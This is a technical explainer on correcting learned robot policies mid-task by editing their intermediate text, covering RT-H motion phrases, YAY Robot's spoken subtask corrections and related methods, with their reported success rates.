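# Correcting robot behavior by editing intermediate language and reasoning

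## How robot policies use words between the task and the movement

A robot policy is the program that turns data from a robot's cameras and other sensors into the robot's next movement. In a learned policy, that program is a neural network. It receives images and an instruction such as "close the pistachio jar", outputs motor commands, and repeats this with new images until the task ends.

Some learned policies also produce words, called intermediate text, between receiving an instruction and outputting motor commands. This text may be a short phrase ("move arm forward"), the next step of the job, or a paragraph of reasoning, and the movement that follows depends on it. A person who sees the robot going wrong can replace the text while the robot is running, which should change the movement. Three systems from 2024 gave the method its present form. In RT-H, the person replaces a motion phrase;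 in YAY Robot, the person speaks the next subtask; and in embodied chain-of-thought, the person rewrites the reasoning.

### From images to motor commands

Many current policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs). Developers start with a vision-language model, which has already learned from large amounts of internet images and text, and train it further to output robot actions. *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024) does this with a 55-billion-parameter model. Each action is a small change in the gripper's position and rotation, plus a command to open or close it and a flag that ends the task. The model expresses each of these numbers as one of 256 discrete values, so it can output a movement the same way it outputs a word.

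Other policies predict an action chunk, a short sequence of future actions, all at once. *Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used such a policy to predict target joint positions for a two-armed robot. Chunks tend to make the motion smoother, and they leave fewer decision points at which an error can enter. But they also limit how quickly a correction can take effect, because new words cannot change actions that the network has already predicted unless the controller discards the rest of the chunk.

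The usual training method is behavior cloning. A person drives the robot through the task many times while a recorder stores the observation $o$, the instruction $l$ and the action $a$ at every step. Training then adjusts the policy $\pi$ to reproduce the recorded actions:

$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{(o,l,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathcal{L}(\pi(a \mid o, l),\, a)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the predicted action is from the recorded one. This objective doesn't measure whether the robot finishes the task. A cloned policy can match the recordings closely and still fail, because one small error takes the robot into a situation that no demonstrator encountered, where the next error is likely to be larger. Most of the need for corrections comes from this weakness.

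### The split into two steps

Belkhale and colleagues write a policy with intermediate text as a product of two parts:

$$\pi(a, z \mid o, g) = \pi_h(z \mid o, g)\;\pi_l(a \mid o, g, z)$$

- $o$ is the observation, here the current camera image.
- $g$ is the task in words, such as "close the pistachio jar".
- $z$ is the intermediate text.
- $a$ is the action that goes to the motors.
- $\pi_h$ is the high-level policy, which gives a probability to each possible text $z$ in view of the image and the task.
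- $\pi_l$ is the low-level policy, which gives a probability to each possible action in view of the image, the task and the text.

This is just the chain rule of probability, so it holds for any $z$, including a string of numbers that no person could read. The design is useful for correction because $z$ consists of ordinary words.

Suppose a robot is closing a jar. Its gripper holds the lid, and the jar stands on the counter, a little to the left. The high-level policy receives the image and the task and outputs "move arm forward". The low-level policy receives the image, the task and that phrase, and outputs a small forward displacement. The arm moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats. Once the lid sits on the jar, the phrase should change to "rotate arm right". If the lid is about to miss, a person watching can type "move arm left". The low-level policy then computes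 $\pi_l(a \mid o, g, \text{"move arm left"})$ instead of $\pi_l(a \mid o, g, \text{"move arm forward"})$, and the arm moves left. Because the low-level policy still receives the image and the task, it can adjust how far left the arm moves to bring the lid to the jar.

The correction changes one input to the low-level policy but doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. When the person stops intervening, the high-level policy supplies $z$ again, and in the same scene it will probably output "move arm forward" again. To remove the mistake, the developers have to store the corrected phrase with the image and train the high-level policy on such pairs. This is a separate step, which may happen hours later or not at all.

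The high-level and low-level policies can share one network. RT-H prompts a single model twice per step, once for the phrase and once for the action, while Shi and colleagues trained separate networks. Their version omits the task $g$ from the formula. The high-level policy uses a brief history of images, and the low-level policy uses only the current observation and the command, so a spoken command doesn't compete with a written task description. In RT-H, the two do compete, and the equation allows a low-level policy to ignore $z$ if the image and the task already predict the recorded actions well enough. Only experiments can show whether a trained policy follows edited words.

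### Motion phrases, subtask commands and reasoning chains

Existing systems use three kinds of intermediate text, which differ mainly in how much of the task they cover.

A language motion is a short phrase for a small movement, such as "move arm forward", that doesn't mention the movement's purpose. RT-H predicts one at every time step. A subtask command is a phrase for the next step of a longer task, such as "pick up the sponge", and usually applies for the whole step. A reasoning chain is a longer text that the policy writes before it acts. It contains a plan, the current subtask, the positions of objects and the next movement. For the jar it might read: "Plan: pick up the lid, put it on the jar, turn it. Now: put the lid on the jar. The jar is to the left of the gripper. Move left."

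Belkhale and colleagues point out that finer text helps the low-level policy more in predicting the action but is harder for the high-level policy to predict. A person who corrects with language motions has to steer the robot phrase by phrase, but only has to trust it to make simple movements. "Pick up the sponge" is far less work, but it helps only if the robot can pick up sponges. A reasoning chain offers more places to intervene, since the person can correct a wrong location for the jar and leave the policy to work out the movement. These kinds of text overlap. The commands in YAY Robot range from "pour into the bag" to "move the left arm towards me", which is effectively a language motion.

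### Correction by taking over the controls

The older way to correct a robot in the middle of a task is teleoperation, in which a person takes over and drives the robot. Belkhale and colleagues used virtual-reality equipment for this when they compared it with typed phrases. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Robot Learning from Verbal Correction*, used a SpaceMouse, a desktop device for steering in three dimensions. In a variant called kinesthetic teaching, the person moves the robot's arm by hand. Liu and colleagues object that such interventions demand special equipment, skill or physical strength. The staffing of their own experiments supports this, since a PhD student with robotics experience did the physical takeovers, while an undergraduate with no robotics experience typed the verbal corrections.

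A takeover can teach the robot a movement it has never made, because it produces the recorded actions that behavior cloning needs. Words can only call up movements that the low-level policy has already learned from demonstrations. For YAY Robot, operators gave these demonstrations by naming each skill aloud and then teleoperating the robot through it. Correction by language still requires this skilled work, but it happens before the robot reaches its user.

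The standard recipe for learning from an expert's corrections is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). It works in rounds. The learner acts, and the expert labels every situation that came up with the action the expert would have taken. These labels join the data from all earlier rounds, and the learner trains on the whole collection. The expert may also share control during a round. In the notation of *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), the policy that acts in round $t$ is

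$$\pi_t = \beta(t)\,\pi^{*} + (1-\beta(t))\,\hat{\pi}_t$$

where $\pi^{*}$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the current learner and $\beta(t)$ is the expert's share. DAgger's answer to the weakness of behavior cloning is that the training data now include the situations into which the learner's own errors lead, with the right action attached. Its inventors tested it on a kart-racing game with a human expert and on Super Mario Bros. with a planning program as the expert.

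Labeling a robot's recording after the fact is harder for a person than for a planning program, because the person must give the correct motor command for a past moment without feeling what the command does. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that people do this badly. HG-DAgger ("human-gated" DAgger) therefore has the person watch the robot, take the controls when it starts to go wrong, and let go once it is back in a good state. The learner trains on the steps the person controlled and discards the robot's own. A later variant, intervention weighted regression, keeps the robot's steps but gives them less weight. On a simulated threading task, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 75.0% for HG-DAgger and 86.7% for the variant.

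Both methods can also be used on intermediate text. Shi and colleagues liken their training on spoken corrections to HG-DAgger applied to the high-level policy, whose "actions" are sentences. The person still decides when to step in, but no longer needs a device to control the robot.

### Language correction before 2024

People corrected robots in words well before robot policies had intermediate text to edit. Those early corrections had to change some other part of the system, and the requirements depended on which part.

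Broad, Arkin and colleagues (2017), in *Real-time natural language corrections for assistive robotic manipulators*, let words change the constraints on a motion planner, a program that computes a path for the arm. A parser matched the user's sentence to an entry in a predefined set of constraints, and the planner looked for a movement that satisfied that constraint. A sentence that matched no entry could not change the plan. The method worked during the run and needed little data, but Cui, Karamcheti and colleagues (2023), in *No, to the Right*, call the hand-designed set brittle and note that the planner required full knowledge of how the environment would respond to the robot.

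*Correcting Robot Plans with Natural Language Feedback* (Sharma, Sundaralingam and colleagues, 2022) replaced the hand-made constraints with a learned cost. Its planner gives each position a cost and looks for the path with the lowest total. Without a correction, the cost is $\mathcal{C}_T + \mathcal{C}_B$, where $\mathcal{C}_T$ is the distance to the goal and $\mathcal{C}_B$ penalizes collisions and impossible joint angles. A neural network turns the user's sentence and an overhead image into a third term, $\mathcal{C}_L = \mathcal{C} * \mathcal{M}$, which is a map of costs multiplied cell by cell with a mask that marks where the map applies. If the user tells the robot to stay away from an object, this term remains in the sum from then on. An instruction such as "go to the left of the bleach" suspends the original goal until the robot gets there.

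In their simulated scenes, the planner got stuck 6.4% of the time. A one-sentence correction got it unstuck in 81% of those cases, and a second sentence raised the figure to 93%. These rates are high, but the planner had the exact coordinates of the goal throughout, and the sentence only had to get it past an obstacle. When the sentence alone specified the goal, the success rate over the full test set was 65%. Cui and colleagues class the method with those that accept corrections only after a run. This seems to be a mistake, since the published algorithm checks for user input at every step. The method's real limitation is that it needs a planner and a cost function for the task. In the 2024 systems, a low-level policy trained on demonstrations replaces both.

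Cui and colleagues used words to change what a joystick does. An arm moves in six or more dimensions and a joystick has two axes, so users of assistive arms normally have to switch between modes. In their system, LILAC, a network takes the robot's state, the positions of the objects and the user's latest sentence, and computes a matrix with six rows and two columns. The system multiplies this matrix by the joystick input to get the arm's movement. After the user says "pick up the book and insert it into the bookshelf", pushing the stick moves the arm through that task. If the book then arrives at the shelf at the wrong angle, the user says "tilt down a little bit", and the same stick controls the tilt.

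Twelve people tried LILAC on tasks such as opening a drawer and watering a plant. They completed more tasks with it than with the same joystick system without corrections, or with a policy that ran on its own after training on the same small set of demonstrations. However, the robot does nothing unless the user keeps steering, and the system needs the coordinates of every object. Some participants soon gave up on the task-level controls and worked mostly in correction mode, controlling one axis at a time, which Cui and colleagues call "glorified end-effector control". The words "rotate" and "tilt" were also ambiguous, since some users meant their own point of view and others the robot's. A better policy does not remove this ambiguity, because it comes from the language.

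OLAF, a system by Liu and colleagues, uses typed corrections to change the training data, so they have no effect on the run in which the user types them. The user stops the robot and types what it should have done, for example "To pickup the tomato sauce, you should move to your left." GPT-4 receives this sentence, the positions of the robot and the objects as text, and a list of simple actions, each along a single dimension, and picks the action that best fits the sentence. OLAF adds this action to the actions the robot took shortly before the stop, on the assumption that people need a second or two to react to an error. It then retrains the policy by behavior cloning on the altered recording.

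Verbal corrections alone raised the success rate by an average of 17.8 percentage points across four simulated tasks, compared with training on the same recordings unaltered. When Liu and colleagues left out the user's sentence, so that GPT-4 chose actions from the task and the positions alone, their results still work out to an average gain of about 9 points, mostly from one task with a coffee machine. OLAF also needs object positions as text and a hand-written prompt for each task, while RT-H and YAY Robot work from camera images and need neither.

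The closest forerunner of editing intermediate text is *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), which did not involve a robot. It prompted a large language model to alternate between actions and "thoughts", or written reasoning. A thought doesn't affect the outside world, but it joins the context for everything the model produces afterwards, so changing a thought can change all the later actions, much as changing $z$ changes $a$. *ReAct* showed this in ALFWorld, a text game in which the player finds and moves household objects. In one game, the model wrote a false statement in a thought and went on to fail. When a person deleted that sentence and added some hints to a later thought, the model completed the task, and the person didn't have to type out tens of actions by hand.

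This was a single example, and Yao and colleagues left systematic tests to later work. It also took place in a text-only environment, where observations are sentences and "take paper 2" always means the same thing. A robot has to turn the edited sentence into a movement of the right size and direction, in a scene it observes only through its cameras, so it needs a low-level policy that has learned to map words to movements.

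## Replacing a motion phrase while the robot moves

RT-H outputs a new motion phrase at every time step, so a person can change the robot's course at almost any moment. The low-level policy learns what the phrases mean from demonstrations that have a phrase for every step, and Belkhale and colleagues had 100,000 demonstrations to label. People often marked the switch between movements at the wrong moment, or misjudged the direction of a movement because of the camera angle. GPT-4V, a leading vision-language model at the time, didn't produce reasonable phrases, so the researchers used a short program to label the demonstrations.

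### Labeling each step from the robot's own movement

The program uses only the robot's record of how it moved, not the camera images. Each step of the record has nine numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation, two for the movement of the robot's base, and one for opening or closing the gripper. The program links each number to a direction in words, so that a positive change along one axis means "up" and a negative one means "down". It then drops every change below a fixed threshold and joins the rest into a phrase, with the largest first.

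Here is one step with invented numbers, on a scale that makes the sizes comparable, and with an invented threshold of 2:

| Part of the movement | Change | Words for it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm forward or backward | 7.5 forward | "move arm forward" | keep, largest |
| Arm left or right | 0.6 left | "move arm left" | drop |
| Arm up or down | 1.2 down | "move arm down" | drop |
| Arm rotation (three numbers) | all below 0.5 | various | drop |
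| Base (two numbers) | 0 | none | drop |
| Gripper | 3.1 closing | "close gripper" | keep, second |

The label for this step is "move arm forward and close gripper". Such combinations yield more than 2,500 phrases, but only about 256 are actively used in the data. The rule is the same for every task, so the developers write it once and pay nothing for further labels.

The method also limits what an operator can usefully type. The labels don't include objects, because a phrase such as "grasp the object handle" would require human annotators or a reliable object detector. They don't include speed either. A forward change of 3 would get the same label as a forward change of 7.5, so the robot has no training examples of "slowly". "Left" always refers to the same axis of the robot, but a user facing the robot has to remember that the direction is relative to the robot.

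### Two questions to one model

RT-H words its two prompts as questions and includes the camera image with each. The first is "What skill should the robot do to" followed by the task, and the answer is a phrase such as "move arm forward". The second is what action the robot should do for the same task "with current skill: move arm forward", and the answer is the string of numbers that moves the arm. A correction replaces only the last few words of the second question.

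The model learns both questions together. Each makes up a quarter of its training samples, and the remaining half is the general image and text data that the vision-language model originally trained on. Belkhale and colleagues also built a version that gives the phrase and the action in one answer. It did about as well on the robot, though its predicted actions were somewhat further from the recorded ones.

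Querying the model for a phrase and then for an action takes twice as long as a single query, which matters with a model of 55 billion parameters. RT-H avoids most of this delay by predicting each phrase one step early. At step 10, for example, the model computes the action from the phrase it predicted at step 9 and, in the same batch, predicts the phrase for step 11. Each step then takes about as long as it would with RT-2, the earlier Google DeepMind model that RT-H builds on, which goes straight from image and task to action. However, each phrase is then based on an image that is one step old. Belkhale and colleagues considered keeping each phrase for a fixed number of steps instead, but decided against it because phrases often have to change at a precise moment.

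### What the operator does

The operator watches the robot and can see the phrase the model just predicted. To replace it, the operator presses a key and types another phrase, or uses a hotkey for a common one. At fixed intervals, the interface prompts the operator to enter a new phrase, keep the current one or return control to the model.

Belkhale and colleagues show two typical cases. When RT-H tried to open a jar, it moved its arm too low to grasp the lid, and the operator could tell it to move the arm up before it hit the jar. When it tried to pull a bowl out from under a cereal dispenser, it didn't reach far enough to grasp the bowl and needed to move its arm further forward first.

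Displaying the phrase helps the operator tell which kind of error has occurred. If the screen shows "move arm down" as the gripper sinks towards the side of the jar, the model has chosen the wrong phrase, and replacing it should fix the problem. If the screen already shows "move arm up" and the arm still sinks, typing "move arm up" will change nothing.

### Why one phrase can produce different movements

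In RT-H, the same phrase produces different movements in different tasks. When the robot was pulling a napkin from a dispenser, "move arm forward" moved the arm forward and towards the dispenser, with a slight tilt that made the napkin easier to grasp. When it was putting a bowl under the cereal dispenser, the same phrase moved the arm forward and slightly down, and turned the gripper so that it wouldn't hit the dispenser. Given "move arm left", the robot moved an oatmeal packet to a point exactly above a bowl in one task and fitted a lid onto a jar in another.

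In the demonstrations, the same phrase covers a wide range of movements. Among recorded steps labeled "move arm forward", the forward change averages 7.7 in the dataset's own units, with a standard deviation of 6.2, so the speed varies widely. The sideways and vertical changes average close to zero but have standard deviations of more than 3. The low-level policy therefore has to work out the exact movement from the image and the task. These figures describe the demonstrators' movements, so the evidence that the policy often succeeds comes only from the runs on the robot.

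An operator correcting the robot therefore supplies a direction, and the policy supplies the rest of the movement. If each phrase triggered a fixed movement, "move arm left" would shift the lid a set distance at a set height, and the operator would also have to correct the height and tilt. Belkhale and colleagues tried hard-coding these movements but gave up because, for many phrases, they found no single movement that was both safe and efficient. They give no success rates for this attempt.

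The policy also followed phrases that were unusual for the task. It pulled the napkin out whether the operator typed "right and down" or "up and backward". While closing a jar, it moved its arm away from the jar on command, although demonstrators rarely did this. The evidence is a few pictured examples, with no count of how often such commands failed.

Later work has found that this dependence on the scene can also cause problems. *Steerable Vision-Language-Action Policies for Embodied Reasoning and Hierarchical Control*, published in 2026, describes a policy that accepts motion phrases and several other kinds of command. When told to "move left", its arm typically moves left and down towards an object if the gripper is empty, and may move left and up towards a container if the gripper is holding something. The policy has learned which tasks usually involve moving left in such a scene, and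 it starts on one of them. This helps when the user wants that task. But if there are several objects on the left, the arm may reach for the wrong one, and "move left" doesn't specify which one the user meant.

*Atomic Motion Coordinate for Language-Steerable and Force-Responsive Manipulation* (2026) addresses the underlying problem that, when only the instruction changes, the arm may continue the movement from the demonstrations instead of moving in the requested direction. Its policy has thirteen basic motions for each arm: six straight movements, six rotations and "hold". It learns these from the arm's joint positions and measured motion, without images, so it cannot come to associate "left" with the appearance of objects that are usually on the left. The policy uses images only afterwards, to turn the chosen motion into actions that suit the scene. RT-H learns what a phrase means and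 how to adapt it to the scene in a single step, so it has no comparable safeguard.

### Success rates with and without a person

Belkhale and colleagues tested RT-H on eight of the hardest tasks in their data:

- turning a bowl upright
- opening a pistachio jar
- closing the jar
- moving a bowl away from a cereal dispenser
- putting a bowl under the dispenser
- placing an oatmeal packet in a bowl
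- taking a scoop from a basket
- pulling a napkin from its dispenser

Each method had ten trials per task, or 80 in all. RT-2, which had trained on the same demonstrations without phrases, succeeded in 25% of its trials. RT-H without corrections succeeded in 40%. When a person corrected RT-H's phrases during the run, its success rate was close to perfect overall and very high even on the tasks that need the most precision.

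Without corrections, RT-H did better than RT-2 on six of the eight tasks, but results varied greatly by task. RT-2 failed every trial on four tasks, and RT-H did so on two. Both pulled out the napkin almost every time but had low success rates on the two jar tasks. In the bowl-turning task, RT-H picked up the bowl in half of its trials, compared with 20% for RT-2, but then had trouble rotating it. RT-H also had trouble grasping the thin rim of the bowl under the dispenser.

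Each task had ten trials, so one success more or less shifts its rate by ten percentage points. The averages are more reliable but still rough. For 80 trials, the Wilson formula that Belkhale and colleagues use for their error bars gives a 95% interval of 17% to 35% for RT-2 and 30% to 51% for RT-H. The advantage of RT-H without corrections could therefore be small, but the effect of live correction is far too large to be due to chance.

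Google DeepMind kept the two-step design in a newer model. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a VLA that can write short thoughts, such as "move gripper to the left so that it is closer to the clothes", before it acts. People can read these thoughts to predict what the robot will do next. The model made considerably more progress on tasks with many steps, such as sorting clothes by color, when this thinking was turned on. That result supports using motion phrases when a robot works alone, but the comparison doesn't test what happens when a person edits a thought.

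Operators could correct RT-H any number of times, so in principle they could steer the arm through the whole task phrase by phrase, much as some users of LILAC ended up controlling one axis at a time. The success rate with a person correcting is therefore an upper bound, and Belkhale and colleagues treat it as one. It shows that the low-level policy can carry out these tasks when someone keeps giving it good phrases. The breakdown by stages suggests that the operator's workload was often modest, since in many cases only one or two stages needed correction, and a few phrases were often enough.

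### Where the errors came from

A second measurement helps locate the weakness. Belkhale and colleagues measured the mean squared error between each model's predicted actions and the recorded ones on demonstrations held out from training. They did this twice for RT-H, once with the phrase the model predicted and once with the true phrase, meaning the one the labeling program had assigned to that step.

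| Model | Error on the Diverse data | Error on the Kitchen data |
|---|---|---|
| RT-2, no phrase | 27.7 | 30.2 |
| RT-H, predicted phrase | 23.6 | 24.9 |
| RT-H, true phrase | 17.8 | 17.9 |

The Kitchen data contain 70,000 demonstrations of six simple kinds of task, such as picking up objects and opening drawers. The Diverse data contain 30,000 demonstrations of 24 more complex kinds, and the eight test tasks come from these. On the Diverse data, adding the phrase step lowered the error by 4.1, and replacing the predicted phrase with the true one lowered it by a further 5.8. The model therefore missed more than half of the possible gain from phrases, because it often chose a different phrase from the one in the data.

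This comparison somewhat overstates the problem. The labeling program derives the true phrase from the recorded action, so the phrase reveals part of what the low-level policy has to predict. The error measure also penalizes good alternative phrases as if they were wrong. Belkhale and colleagues looked at the model's three most likely phrases for a scene and found cases where phrases as different as "move arm left" and "close gripper" were each a reasonable next move.

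The live test doesn't have this problem, because its measure is finished tasks. Changing only the phrases, again with the same low-level policy, raised success from 40% to nearly 100%. Together, the two results are good evidence that choosing the phrase was a bottleneck for RT-H. They don't rule out errors in the low-level policy, because an operator can also use phrases to make up for a badly executed movement.

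Ordinary words helped the model as well as the operator. Performance dropped sharply when Belkhale and colleagues replaced each phrase with an arbitrary number. "Move arm forward" and "move arm forward and left" share most of their words, so what the model learns about one can help with the other, but arbitrary numbers remove this overlap. Another variant sorted the recorded actions into 256 groups of similar movements and used the group numbers in place of phrases. It did slightly worse than RT-H on average but better at opening and closing the jar, perhaps because the groups captured finer differences between movements than the phrases did. However, an operator would have no natural way to correct a robot whose intermediate output is a group number.

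### Tasks the robot had never seen

With corrections, RT-H also completed some tasks that were missing from its training data. Belkhale and colleagues show four: pouring from a paper cup into a bowl, wiping a table with a sponge, unstacking cups, and putting an apple into the pistachio jar. All four begin with picking something up. The robot had practiced this with many other objects and did it without help. In the unstacking task, the operator stepped in only after the robot had picked up the cups. In the apple task, the robot also carried the apple close to the jar before it needed help.

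This is how the method should work if the low-level policy has learned phrases in a way that carries over between tasks. The high-level policy was not trained on what comes after picking up the apple, but "move arm down" and "open gripper" appear in other tasks. But the evidence is pictures and videos of successful runs. Without the number of attempts, readers can't calculate a success rate. The examples also don't show how RT-H would perform on a new task that requires an unfamiliar movement.

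### How RT-H fails

Predicting phrases also introduces new failures. A run of wrong phrases can make the low-level policy swing the arm back and forth or do the wrong thing in situations where a model without phrases might have carried on. RT-H sometimes got stuck after closing its gripper because it kept predicting "close gripper". Belkhale and colleagues attribute this to the very small visual difference between a closing gripper and a closed one. Since the gripper is already shut, the command moves nothing, the next image looks the same, and the model predicts the same phrase again. An operator can break this loop with a single phrase such as "move arm up".

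Overshooting is harder to prevent with words. When told "move arm left", the arm sometimes went too far, and the phrase cannot specify a distance. The operator has to end the movement by changing the phrase at the right moment, but the typed phrase stays in effect until the interface next prompts for input. In the experiments with the steerable policy of 2026, a person could give a new command only every two seconds. At a hypothetical speed of 10 centimeters per second, an arm would move 20 centimeters in that time, more than enough to carry a lid past its jar.

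## Overriding the next subtask by voice

A person correcting RT-H steers one small movement at a time. In YAY Robot, the person speaks commands into a microphone near the robot, and each one usually covers a few seconds of work, such as "pick up the sponge" or "pour into the bag". The two-armed robot does jobs with many steps, such as holding a small ziploc bag and putting three objects into it.

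### How the robot chooses its own command

The high-level policy chooses a command every four seconds, which Shi and colleagues give as the average length of a skill. Its input is up to four images from each of four cameras, taken one second apart. A single image often isn't enough to determine the right command. For example, when the scoop is close to the food containers, "tilt the scoop down" and "go a bit higher" can both be reasonable.

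The network turns the images into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a sentence. A language model called DistilBERT has already turned every command in the training data into an embedding. The program picks the command whose embedding is most similar to the one from the images, instead of writing a new command word by word. For example, if the similarity is 0.82 for "pick up the sharpie", 0.74 for "move towards the sharpie" and 0.61 for "pick up the sponge" (invented numbers), the robot gets the command "pick up the sharpie".

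During training, Shi and colleagues convert these similarities into probabilities:

$$P(z \mid o_{t-k:t}) = \frac{\exp\big(\cos(e, e_z)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{z'} \exp\big(\cos(e, e_{z'})/\tau\big)}$$

Here $o_{t-k:t}$ is the recent history of images, $e$ is the embedding the network computes from it, and $e_z$ is the embedding of command $z$. The learned number $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the closest match. Training raises the probability of the command the operator spoke at that point.

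The high-level policy can therefore only repeat commands that an operator once used, but spoken corrections bypass this matching step, so a user can say anything.

### From "stop" to a new movement

A user who sees a mistake says "stop" (the more polite "pardon" also works) and then says what the robot should do. The pause gives the user time to find the words before the robot goes any further with the old command. The correction then goes straight to the low-level policy:

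$$\pi_{\text{deploy}}(a_t \mid o_{t-k:t}) = \begin{cases} \pi_l(a_t \mid o_t, z^{\text{user}}) & \text{if the user intervenes} \\ \pi_l(a_t \mid o_t, z^{\text{model}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$z^{\text{user}}$ is the spoken correction, and $z^{\text{model}}$ is the command that the high-level policy gives the highest probability. The same low-level policy carries out either command. Its inputs are the current images, the joint positions and the command's embedding, none of which indicates who chose the command.

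One of the failures that Shi and colleagues describe is a missed grasp during bag packing, which the user fixes with "move to the left". With some details filled in for illustration, it goes like this:

1. The high-level policy chooses "pick up the sharpie". The gripper comes down slightly to the right of the pen and closes on nothing.
2. The next images still show a pen on the table, so the high-level policy is likely to choose "pick up the sharpie" again, and the gripper may miss in the same way.
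3. The user says "stop", then "move to the left".
4. The low-level policy receives this command with the current images and moves the gripper left, over the pen.
5. The high-level policy takes over again and chooses "pick up the sharpie". This time the grasp starts from a better position.

The high-level policy had the right subtask all along. The low-level policy carried it out badly, and a smaller command made up for that.

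Some mistakes, such as pouring nuts onto the table, can't be undone by a later command, so the user has to tell the robot to adjust the scoop or the bag before the nuts spill. The user can do this at any moment, while the high-level policy chooses a command only every four seconds. Live corrections may therefore help partly because they are better timed, and the experiments don't separate this from the effect of better commands.

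### Why the robot can follow a correction

Many policies can't follow a new command in the middle of a task. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation by giving a policy the wrong task and replacing it with the right one after three action chunks. The robot completed the new task in only 7% of episodes, because the half-finished wrong task had left it in situations that its training data didn't cover, such as holding the wrong object. When they made the robot retrace its movements with the gripper open before starting the new task, it completed between 91% and 100% of tasks in which the first request had been misheard or the user had changed their mind. Retracing needs no extra training, but it wouldn't help if the robot had already spilled something, such as nuts.

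YAY Robot recovers from mistakes without retracing its movements, because its low-level policy has learned from demonstrations that include mistakes and recoveries. Shi and colleagues reduced the work of labeling these demonstrations by having the operator describe each skill aloud before demonstrating it. Whisper, a speech recognition program, transcribes the descriptions, and the software matches the text to the robot's movements, so nobody has to watch the videos afterwards to mark where each skill starts and ends.

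The operator has two foot pedals, one for ordinary instructions and one for corrections. For example, if the operator says "put the sponge into the bag" but the sponge catches on the edge, the operator presses the correction pedal, says "use the sponge to open the bag" and demonstrates it. The software keeps the correction but drops the segment before it, because that segment shows the mistake. Otherwise, behavior cloning could teach the robot to make the same mistake.

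The evidence for the filter is thin. Shi and colleagues tested it on a policy without intermediate text, which got one item into the bag in 5 of 20 trials (25%) after training on filtered data and in 2 of 20 (10%) after training on all the data. For two items, training on all the data did slightly better, with one success against none.

Robots also make different mistakes from their operators, so the operators' recoveries don't cover everything a user might want to correct. Shi and colleagues therefore trained a policy on the data they had and watched it work. Whenever an operator wished they could tell the robot to do something, such as adjust its gripper slightly, they added demonstrations of that correction to the next round of data collection.

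Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), two of whom had also worked on YAY Robot, used a similar design for surgery in *SRT-H*. Their operators deliberately put the instruments into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated the recovery. The high-level policy outputs a task instruction, a corrective instruction such as "move the left gripper closer to me", and a flag that determines which of the two reaches the low-level policy. Without human help, the robot completed the clipping and cutting stage of gallbladder removal on all eight pig gallbladders in the test, none of which were in its training data. The robot can also follow spoken corrections, according to Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig*, but the high-level policy generated the commands in those eight procedures.

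### Success rates with and without live corrections

Shi and colleagues tested YAY Robot on three tasks:

- **Bag packing.** The robot puts a sharpie, a tape holder and a sponge into a ziploc bag. The tape holder fits with about two millimeters to spare.
- **Trail mix.** The robot scoops three ingredients, one after another, and pours them into a bag.
- **Plate cleaning.** The robot picks up a plate and a sponge and wipes off 12 sticky gummy bears.

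Each evaluation had 20 trials. The table compares a policy without intermediate text, YAY Robot choosing its own commands, and YAY Robot with a person correcting it. The stages are cumulative, so "3 items" means all three ended up in the bag.

| Task and stage | No intermediate text | YAY Robot alone | YAY Robot with live corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag packing, 1 item | 25% | 65% | 90–100% |
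| Bag packing, 2 items | 0% | 20% | 45–70% |
| Bag packing, 3 items | 0% | 0% | 25–50% |
| Trail mix, 1 ingredient | 60% | 55% | 85–100% |
| Trail mix, 2 ingredients | 20% | 35% | 65–80% |
| Trail mix, 3 ingredients | 5% | 20% | 50–65% |
| Plate cleaning, plate and sponge ready | 80% | 85% | 100% |
| Plate cleaning, gummies removed | 55% | 60% | 85% |

The ranges in the last column come from adding the gains that Shi and colleagues report for live corrections to the rates without corrections, with a ceiling of 100%. The gains per stage are 25 to 50 percentage points in bag packing, 30 to 45 in trail mix and 15 to 25 in plate cleaning. Only one pair of values fits plate cleaning, because the first stage starts at 85% and can't rise by more than 15 points. The 25-point gain must therefore belong to the second stage, which counts how many of the 12 gummies the robot removed.

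In their introduction, Shi and colleagues write that live corrections lead to an improvement "from 15% to 50%". This appears to be the range of these gains, since the smallest gain at any stage is 15 points and the largest is 50. The figures don't appear to be success rates before and after corrections, because without corrections no stage had a success rate of 15%, and the final stages of the three tasks average about 27%.

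Without live corrections, the robot never packed all three items. Even with a person choosing the commands, it packed all three in at most half of the trials. Shi and colleagues regard the person as a nearly optimal high-level policy and conclude that further progress has to come from a better low-level policy. With RT-H, by contrast, good phrases alone brought the success rate close to 100%. Part of the reason may be that YAY Robot's tasks are longer and leave more chances to fail. If a robot gets each item into the bag 80% of the time, it will pack all three only about 51% of the time ($0.8^3$).

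The operators had no background in computer science or robotics research, which suggests that ordinary users could give these corrections. But operators also recorded the demonstrations, so they had a good idea of which commands the robot could follow. A new user would have to find that out by trial and error.

The training data already contained corrections, so the person had no more skills to choose from than the model did. But the high-level policy rarely used these corrections and mostly chose ordinary task steps. Shi and colleagues later fine-tuned it on the recorded interventions to make it use corrections more often.

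### Other ways of choosing the commands

Shi and colleagues also tested three replacements for the high-level policy. The first was a script that gave the commands in the best fixed order they had seen in the robot's own runs. It scored up to 30 points lower than the learned policy because a script can't react to mistakes. If the robot fails to pick up the sponge, the script still gives the next command, "put the sponge into the bag".

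The second, GPT-4V, received a task description, a list of 50 useful commands and new camera images every four seconds. Its first two or three choices were usually reasonable, but then it began to misjudge the scene. In one run, GPT-4V reported that the robot had picked up the sponge and chose "put the sponge in the bag", although the sponge was still on the table, some distance from the gripper. In another, a person pointed out this kind of mistake, and GPT-4V switched to "lower the gripper" although the gripper was already touching the table. Photos from better angles didn't help.

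Shi and colleagues concluded that vision-language models not trained on robot data weren't reliable enough for this role. Newer models can do at least part of it. In the *RoboThink* experiments with misheard and changed requests, a general-purpose model (Claude Opus 5.5 by default) monitored the robot, detected that it was doing the wrong task and rewrote the instruction.

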